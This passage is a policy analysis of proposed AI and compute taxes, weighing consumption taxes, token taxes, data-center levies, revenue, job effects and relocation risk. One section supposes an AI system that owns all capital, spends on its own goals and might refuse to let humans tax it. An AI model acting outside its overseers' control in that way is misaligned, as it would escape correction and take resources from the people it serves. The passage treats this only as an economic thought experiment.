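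Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that an economy without labor is an extreme case, and that a capital tax would hurt workers as long as labor mattered. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 20% tax on returns means an investment must earn 5% before tax, so nobody funds a machine that would earn 4.5%. The saver still gets 4% elsewhere, while the worker who would have used the machine is less productive and earns less. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving abroad, but they could still save less.

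Albrecht also doubts that capital would grow without limit. If new chips made old ones lose 30% of their value each year, a machine would have to earn about 33% a year to be worth buying, no matter how many machines the economy already had.

Much of this disagreement is about timing, since Albrecht describes an economy that still pays wages and Trammell and Patel describe one that no longer does. But they would disagree even about a fully automated economy, because Trammell and Patel care about who owns the economy as well as who consumes. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone would not discourage saving in such an economy, but they object that it would still let ownership concentrate.

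Suppose an AI investor earns $10 billion in a year and buys $100 million of goods. A 25% consumption tax collects $25 million, or 0.25% of the investor's income, while a 25% tax on the return collects $2.5 billion. The investor still owes consumption tax on the rest if it is ever spent, but until then can use it to control companies or influence politics. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, gives a related reason to tax capital, which is that people may accept an economic system more readily if its biggest winners visibly contribute. He thinks this greater acceptance could be worth far more than the investment the tax discourages.

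### When AI does the consuming

A consumption tax fails if people no longer consume much of what the economy makes. To study this case, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI system that owns all the capital. Each year it spends part of its resources on its own goals, and the government can't tax that spending. The government taxes the rest, which the AI would otherwise reinvest, and people live on the proceeds. Taxing more gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow.

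In the simplest version, the best tax rate is:

Tax rate = 1 − β

The discount factor β measures patience. If β is 0.97, people value a benefit next year at 97% of the same benefit today, and the tax rate is 3% a year. If β is 0.96, a more common estimate, the tax rate is 4% a year.

The tax applies to the capital as well as what it earns. Suppose $100 billion of AI capital grows to $120 billion in a year, after the AI's own spending. A 3% tax on the $120 billion takes $3.6 billion, which is 18% of the $20 billion gain. If the gain were only $5 billion, the tax would take $3.15 billion, or 63% of it. The table compares the 3% tax with a 10% tax, assuming the capital keeps growing by 20% a year before tax.

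| Year | Payment to people with a 3% tax ($ billion) | With a 10% tax ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 24.0 |
| 18 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
| 30 | 294.4 | 111.8 |

People get more from the higher tax for 17 years and less after that. The 3% answer depends on an assumption about how they value this trade. Faster growth increases the reward for waiting, but it also makes people in the future richer, so an extra dollar helps them less. In the simplest version the two effects cancel out, and the growth rate doesn't matter. If the second effect is stronger, people should take more now. With another common assumption about preferences and the same discount factor of 0.97, Korinek and Lockwood's more general formula gives about 10%. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what the rate depends on than for choosing a rate.

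A compute tax would make sense at this point, since computing hardware would be the AI's main productive asset. Korinek and Lockwood would limit it to autonomous AI systems and keep exempting AI development. The corporate income tax could be a model, but its deductions for depreciation and interest shield the ordinary return on capital, which the compute tax is meant to reach.

Weinzierl questions whether the second stage needs a new theory. If people still controlled the AI, the economy would be so rich that discouraging some investment would hardly matter. If they didn't, it is unclear why the AI would let them tax it.

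### A business that replaces its staff pays nothing

An insurer that replaces an $80,000 employee with $20,000 of AI services would owe or bear up to $600 in tax under Casar's bill at the starting rate. Under a 5% VAT, it would pay $1,000 in tax with the purchase and get it back. The VAT would not affect its decision, which is what Korinek and Lockwood intend in the first stage. A person who asks a chatbot for a love letter would pay the VAT, even though that use doesn't replace a worker.

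That makes the design a poor fit for people who want a tax to slow automation. Korinek and Lockwood mostly set this aim aside, but they discuss an argument that Korinek made with the economist Joseph Stiglitz for taxing technology that replaces workers. If compensating people after they lose their jobs is costly, a tax that steers companies toward tools that help employees may be worth some lost efficiency. Korinek and Lockwood say this could apply to compute and token taxes too. The argument works only while human labor is still valuable, so the case for taxing business use of AI is strongest early on, when their revenue argument favors exempting it. Jacquet and Lehmann also question the Diamond and Mirrlees theorem because AI and robotics can change what people earn before tax.

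The insurance example also assumed that $10 of an employee's time costs the economy $10. This is reasonable if the employee could do equally valuable work elsewhere. If the employee would otherwise face long-term unemployment, keeping them wastes much less than $1 per claim and may waste nothing.

How the government spends the money could still affect automation. Weinzierl sees displaced workers as a bigger problem than finding new revenue, and suggests using a consumption tax to pay for large subsidies for work. If a subsidy cut the cost of the employee's time from $10 to $8.50 per claim, the insurer would choose the employee over $9 of AI. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because wages are payments to households rather than purchases from another business. Cutting payroll taxes would also reduce the incentive to automate. The employer of the $80,000 worker now saves $6,120 in payroll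 tax by automating the job, and would lose that incentive if Congress replaced the payroll tax with a consumption tax.

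## What each base would raise and how far it would slow automation

At the rates under discussion in 2026, most compute taxes would add less than $2 to the cost of $100 of AI services, and Representative Casar's token tax would add about $3. Taxes of this size could raise billions of dollars a year, but they would change few decisions about whether to replace a worker with AI.

### The designs on one scale

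The last column of the table shows each tax on the hypothetical server, which costs $400,000 and earns $300,000 a year from AI services. Taxes on buying the server are spread over five years. The revenue figures are official (from a government), published (an estimate from another source) or calculated (from the figures explained below the table).

| Design | Base | Who pays | Rate | Revenue in a year | Tax per $100 of AI services |
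|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tariff without its data center exemption | Imported chips and servers | Importers | 25% | $72 billion (calculated) | $6.67 |
| Warner, S. 5054 | Timing of depreciation | Owners of AI data centers | Equal to 2.6% of the purchase price | $3 billion on average (published) | $0.69 |
| Prince William County | Value of computer equipment | Equipment owners | $4.15 per $100 of value in 2025 | $241 million (official) | $1.50 |
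| Virginia | Kilowatt-hours | Holders of utility accounts | 1.1 cents | $600 million (official forecast) | $0.37 |
| Salinas, H.R. 10102 | Kilowatt-hours | Data centers | 1 cent | $1.76 billion (published) | $0.33 |
| Wyden | Data center receipts | Data center operators | 2% (assumed) | $4.2 billion (calculated) | $1.33 |
| Casar, H.R. 10044 | Token value or AI sales | AI companies | 3% of sales | $9.5 billion (calculated) | $3.00 |
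| Schatz | AI company revenue | AI companies | Not announced | Unknown | About $1 per percentage point |
| Korinek and Lockwood | Sales to final consumers | Households | 5% (assumed) | $3.2 billion (calculated) | $1.00 |
| Sanders, S. 4825 | Company shares | Shareholders | 50%, once | Up to $350 billion in payouts (calculated from his $7 trillion estimate) | $0 |

The tariff figure assumes that imports continue at the pace of early 2026. The Wyden figure starts from the roughly $700 billion that the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff expect hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026. Spread over five years, that is $140 billion a year. Other costs and a 10% markup would bring the deemed minimum receipts to about $210 billion, if the proportions are the same as in the earlier example of a 10,000-server data center. A 2% tax on that would raise $4.2 billion.

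The hypothetical developer's sales are one and a half times its rent. At the same ratio, AI companies would sell $315 billion of services a year. Casar's 3% tax would raise $9.5 billion from those sales, and a 5% tax on the fifth of those services that households buy would raise $3.2 billion.

These are rough figures. Some of the new data centers are abroad or do little AI work, and the AI sales may never reach $315 billion. But the calculation leaves out data centers built in 2024 and 2025. Lautz and colleagues cite a lower Goldman Sachs estimate of $581 billion for a few hyperscalers, which would reduce all three results by 17%.

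The tariff would raise far more than any of the bills that tax AI companies or data centers in cash, and the president could end its data center exemption without Congress. It would also discourage AI more, because 25% of the hardware's price is much more than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour or 2% of receipts.

Albrecht reports that Korinek told the Wall Street Journal a compute tax would raise some money but "would not really make a significant impact." The table mostly supports this. Casar's $9.5 billion is about $27 per American. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year, or 13 times the assumed AI sales, so a tax on those sales couldn't pay for it at any plausible rate.

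Gordon and Patel also doubt that an AI tax could do much about the national debt. They cite a working paper by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, in which AI lowers projected federal debt by 39 to 49 percentage points of gross domestic product (GDP) over three decades. Even in the best case, debt would rise from 101% of GDP to about 126%, compared with 175% without AI. The reduction is largest when AI replaces workers and the gains go to owners of capital, even though the government taxes only a fraction of those gains. If it taxed them at ordinary rates, debt would fall below its current share of GDP.

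That result weakens the argument that automation will deprive the government of tax revenue. The technology policy think tank ITIF similarly calculates, in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, that labor's share of income, now about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. It has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. But past declines are a poor guide to an economy in which AI could do most jobs, the case supporters of these taxes want to prepare for. The government might also need more revenue if it had many more unemployed people to support.

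### Why a tax that slows AI shrinks its own base

Gordon and Patel argue that a tax on AI raises money and reduces the use of AI, and that these two effects "pull in opposite directions." A sharp drop in use leaves less to tax, so the tax raises a lot of money only if people keep using AI.

A simple formula shows how strong this conflict is:

Revenue = rate × base × (1 + rate)^(−elasticity)

The base is what customers would spend on AI without the tax. The elasticity is how strongly they respond to price, so at an elasticity of 2, a 1% price increase reduces use by about 2%. The formula assumes that sellers pass the full tax on to customers, so a 30% tax raises prices by 30%. The table starts from $100 billion of AI sales.

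| Tax rate | Fall in use, elasticity 1 | Revenue, elasticity 1 ($ billion) | Fall in use, elasticity 2 | Revenue, elasticity 2 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 2.9 | 5.7% | 2.8 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9.1 | 17.4% | 8.3 |
| 30% | 23.1% | 23.1 | 40.8% | 17.8 |
| 100% | 50.0% | 50.0 | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| 200% | 66.7% | 66.7 | 88.9% | 22.2 |

For any elasticity above 1, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1 / (elasticity − 1), which is 100% at an elasticity of 2. Below that rate, the conflict between raising revenue and slowing automation is milder than Gordon and Patel's wording suggests. A 30% tax cuts AI use by 41% and still raises six times as much as a 3% tax.

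The greater harm from a high rate is to customers who stop using AI, because they lose something useful and the government collects nothing from them. At an elasticity of 2, a 3% tax destroys about 3 cents of benefit for every dollar it raises, while a 30% tax destroys about 30 cents. Albrecht makes the general point that the waste from a tax grows with roughly the square of its rate, so a narrow tax that has to raise a lot of money is especially wasteful.

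Developers might not pass on the whole tax. If they absorbed half of a 30% tax through lower profits or larger losses, prices would rise by 15% and use would fall by 24% instead of 41%.

Gordon and Patel see taxing windfall profits as one way around the conflict. If a company earns far more than it needed to justify an investment, the government can take part of the excess without making the investment unprofitable. But they think the existing tax system has trouble capturing such profits and that substantial revenue could be years away.

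### How strongly customers respond to price

The few available estimates put the elasticity closer to 1 than 2. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate short-run elasticities "just above one." The blogger whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, finds almost exactly one in data from OpenRouter, a service where developers buy access to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same service, finds that overall demand is inelastic, meaning that use falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises.

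None of these estimates measures the response to a tax. If one developer raises its price, customers can switch to another developer's model, but a tax would raise every developer's price. Total AI use might therefore fall less than the estimates imply. Over several years, it could instead fall more as businesses redesigned their software or moved to open-weight models on their own servers, which Casar's bill taxes only if the business cuts labor costs.

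Customers also differ widely in ways the overall figure doesn't show. *State of AI* finds that businesses will pay high prices for AI in critical tasks, while hobbyists and cost-sensitive developers switch to cheaper models. A tax would therefore probably lead students to cancel projects before it led businesses such as insurers to rehire claims handlers.

Customers can also respond by using fewer tokens per request. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a 1% price increase reduces tokens per request by about 0.12%. The estimate is weak, since one version of the calculation gives an increase, and the paper later treats the effect as zero. Coding agents, AI systems that write software, used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. Any effect of a 3% tax would be hard to notice against that growth.

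### When would a tax save a job?

The $80,000 employee from the earlier example costs $86,120 a year with payroll tax, while AI can do the same job for $20,000. A 3% tax adds $600 to the cost of the AI, so the employer still saves more than $65,000 by automating. The tax rate would have to exceed about 331% for the employee to be cheaper.

A small tax changes an employer's choice between an employee and AI only when the two cost almost the same. If the employee costs about $86,120 and the AI costs $85,000, a 3% tax raises the AI's cost to $87,550, so the employer keeps the employee. The tax has this effect only if the AI costs between about $83,600 and $86,120 before tax.

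The effect on many jobs depends on how many are near that line. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs like this one, and the cost of using AI for each is spread evenly from zero to $172,240, twice the cost of an employee. Demand for AI in this example has an elasticity of 2.

| Tax on AI | Jobs automated | Jobs the tax saves | Revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 485 | 15 | 0.6 |
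| 30% | 385 | 115 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 250 | 250 | 5.4 |

The 30% tax reduces pre-tax spending on AI by 41%, but the number of automated jobs by only 23%. The jobs it saves are those that need the most expensive AI, so each accounts for a large share of the spending. A fall in AI use therefore overstates how many jobs a tax saves, at least in this example.

The revenue may matter more to workers than the saved jobs do. The government could give about $1,250 to each of the 485 workers displaced under the 3% tax, or about $9,900 to each of the 385 displaced under the 30% tax.

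The saved jobs may not last long either. Gates and Johnson want to give workers time to adjust, but if the cost of doing a given job with AI halved every year, a 3% tax would delay automation by about 16 days and a 30% tax by about four and a half months. Token prices have been falling much faster than that, although employers also have to pay for software and for people who check the AI's work, and those costs may fall more slowly.

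A tax on AI could also reduce employment where AI makes employees more productive. Suppose an analyst costs $86,120 a year and uses $10,000 of AI services, and together they bring in $96,200, leaving the employer $80. A 3% tax on the AI services adds $300 to the cost, so the employer would lose $220 a year by keeping the job. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that both groups of compute tax supporters, those who want to slow AI and those who want revenue, overlook AI's role in making employees more productive.

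### Taxing workers less instead

Erik Brynjolfsson would correct the tax system's favorable treatment of machines before adding a new tax. As Albrecht summarizes the argument, a company with 1,000 workers pays more total tax, including payroll taxes, than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines.

Ramzanali cites a 2020 Brookings paper on the size of this gap, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* They put the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5% to 33.5%, compared with about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 tax law. The labor figure includes taxes that employees pay on their wages, so the gap is much wider than the 7.65% payroll tax that employers pay.

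Congress could narrow the gap by repealing the employer's payroll tax. The $80,000 employee would then cost $80,000, and the employer would face the same choice as under a 7.65% tax on AI. Either change would save about 36 of the 1,000 jobs in the example. But the tax on AI would raise $1.4 million, while the repeal would eliminate the $3.1 million in payroll tax that employers now pay on the 500 workers they keep.

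Repeal would also reach automation that a compute tax misses, such as a warehouse robot that runs on an ordinary computer, and it wouldn't make AI more expensive for anyone. If the aim is to protect jobs, Brynjolfsson's proposal is the better tool. But it would be very expensive, because payroll taxes provide about 36% of federal revenue and employers pay roughly half of them. Congress would have to replace that money, perhaps with a consumption tax or the higher taxes on capital income that Gordon and Patel prefer.

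Neither change would preserve the job that AI can do for $20,000, because the employer would still save $60,000 by automating even if it owed no payroll tax.

### What happens to drug discovery and forecasting

Restrepo helped estimate the gap but opposes a compute tax. According to PYMNTS, he told the Journal that AI already helps with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and that a tax on computing power would slow those uses too. Albrecht quotes him asking, "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?"

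If a drug company spends $10 million a year on AI services, Casar's tax would add as much as $300,000 to that cost, and the Salinas electricity tax would add about $33,000. A tax on household purchases would add nothing, since the company is a business. Casar's bill excludes some research, but the exclusion might cover a university laboratory and not necessarily a drug company.

At these rates, the tax would stop only projects that were barely worth starting, so it would save few jobs. For the same reason, critics who argue that a small compute tax would do little to slow automation should also expect it to do little harm to drug discovery.

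Losing a useful project can do more harm than its small profit suggests. Suppose a company expects a new drug to bring in $10.2 million and would spend $10 million on AI services to develop it. A 3% tax on those services would turn the $200,000 profit into a $100,000 loss, so the company would drop the project. Patients might have gained far more from the drug than the company would have earned.

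Restrepo's objection is much stronger against a tax high enough to protect many jobs. A 30% tax would add $3 million to the drug company's bill, whether or not the research replaced any workers. A government could exempt medical research, but it would then have to define it. It could also use some of the revenue to fund the research directly, which would at least let it choose which projects to support.

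### Would the computing move abroad?

ITIF argues that an American compute tax wouldn't slow AI worldwide and would only send investment to other countries. It names Brazil and Mexico as the newest hotspots for data center investment and says the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a hub. Restrepo and the Tax Foundation also warn that taxes could push AI development abroad.

Whether a company could avoid the tax by moving its servers depends on what the government taxes. It could avoid the Salinas and Wyden taxes by putting its next data center in Canada, unless Wyden's final bill covers foreign data centers that serve American customers. Moving servers would not avoid a tax based on where the customer is, as in the designs of Korinek and Lockwood and of Irwin and colleagues. Irwin and colleagues add that their approach would let countries with few data centers tax the AI that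 their residents use.

Under a tax on data centers, the cost of delay would give owners a strong reason not to build abroad. The 100-megawatt site from the earlier example earns $1.75 billion a year in rent and would owe $35 million a year under a 2% receipts tax. If building abroad took one month longer, the owner would lose about $146 million in rent, or about four years of the tax. But if a foreign site could get electricity a month sooner, the owner would have reason to go abroad even without the tax.

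The evidence from existing taxes is limited. ITIF says companies have started looking abroad as American policymakers resist new data centers, but that resistance includes much more than taxes. Growth in Prince William County shows that a local tax doesn't always keep data centers away, but the county's location may be harder to replace than a country's.

Virginia's electricity tax is too new for its effects to be known. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that it could deter investment and jobs, according to Particle News' *Virginia Democrats Strike Deal to Temporarily Tax Data Center Power*. The state's past growth occurred under a much lower tax. Large users paid $875 per million kilowatt-hours before the new tax added $11,000, as Bacon's Rebellion explains in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*.

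Virginia may have limited the risk by continuing to exempt equipment from sales tax. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) describes this as a possible model for other states, which could keep their investment incentives and then tax data centers as they operate. A company can't easily move a building it has paid for, but it replaces the servers every few years and could put the next set elsewhere if the tax became too high.

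At a 30% rate, the 100 megawatt site would owe $525 million a year. If the owner went abroad instead, the tax saved in the first year or two could cover the cost of a few months' delay. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that, without international cooperation, technology companies would avoid much of the tax through tax havens and transfers between their own subsidiaries. A single country could therefore tax data centers for revenue more easily than it could tax them heavily enough to slow automation.

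The relocation ITIF warns about would also reduce the productivity losses it warns about. If data centers moved to Mexico and Americans could buy AI from there at nearly the old price, a tax on American data centers would do little to slow American drug research. The United States would instead lose construction work, local tax revenue and perhaps some of its lead in AI.

### Is there a workable definition?

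Albrecht argues that any definition of taxable compute will be either so narrow that companies can relabel their computing to avoid the tax or so broad that it "taxes everything with a processor." Schmad (2026) reports in *Top Senate Dem’s new tax idea gets torched* that critics already consider Wyden's plan too broad and call it a national internet tax.

The table compares the tests that the designs use. Each one applies the tax to something its supporters probably don't care about and leaves out something they do care about.

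| Design | What makes something taxable | Example of what it catches | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tariff | Chip performance and memory bandwidth | A fast chip for scientific simulation | AI on slower chips |
| Warner | At least one GPU and 20% AI use | Photo storage in the same building | A building with 19% AI use |
| Virginia and Salinas | A data center of about 1 megawatt or more | Hospital records and bitcoin mining | AI on a phone or office server |
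| Wyden | Receipts of a data center in the US | Ordinary web hosting | A data center in Toronto |
| Casar | Tokens or sales of a foundation model | AI that helps an employee | An open-weight model that replaces nobody on paper |
| Korinek and Lockwood | A sale to a final consumer | A chatbot's love letter | AI that replaces an insurer's staff |
| Sanders | $200 million of AI business, with separate tests for each type | A supercomputer that only forecasts weather | A small model trained on a large model's answers |

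Albrecht is right that none of these tests isolates the AI that replaces workers, but a tax can work without doing so. An electricity meter gives the same reading whatever a company calls its computing, and customers keep copies of their invoices for tokens. A government that relies on these records will tax a good deal of computing that has nothing to do with jobs, but at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour that may be acceptable in exchange for a tax that is easy to collect.

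A broad tax can also be better targeted in practice than its wording suggests. In Prince William County, data centers pay nearly all of the tax on business computers. Their share would be lower nationwide, since few counties have so many data centers, but the example shows that a tax on "everything with a processor" can leave most businesses paying very little.

Tests that depend on purpose are much more vulnerable to Albrecht's criticism. With both Warner's 20% test and Casar's rule for open-weight models, the company that would owe the tax holds most of the evidence.

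Exemptions make the problem worse. Albrecht expects requests to exempt medical AI, climate modeling and national security, and calls each exemption a target for lobbyists. Lautz and colleagues note that Wyden's plan already exempts "internet infrastructure" and small local operators without defining either. Even at a low tax rate, a company that came close to qualifying for an exemption would have a reason to dispute where the boundary lies.

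The higher the tax rate, the more a company can save by arguing that its revenue does not come from AI. Suppose a software company sells $100 million of products that include an AI assistant. If it persuades the tax authorities that half of the revenue does not come from AI, it saves $1.5 million a year at a 3% rate and $15 million at 30%. A definition of AI revenue that works well enough for a small tax might therefore fail under a tax meant to slow automation.

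Albrecht prefers a broad consumption tax, which would not require deciding what counts as AI. Tax authorities would still have to separate business purchases from private ones, but countries with a VAT already do that for phones, cars and laptops.
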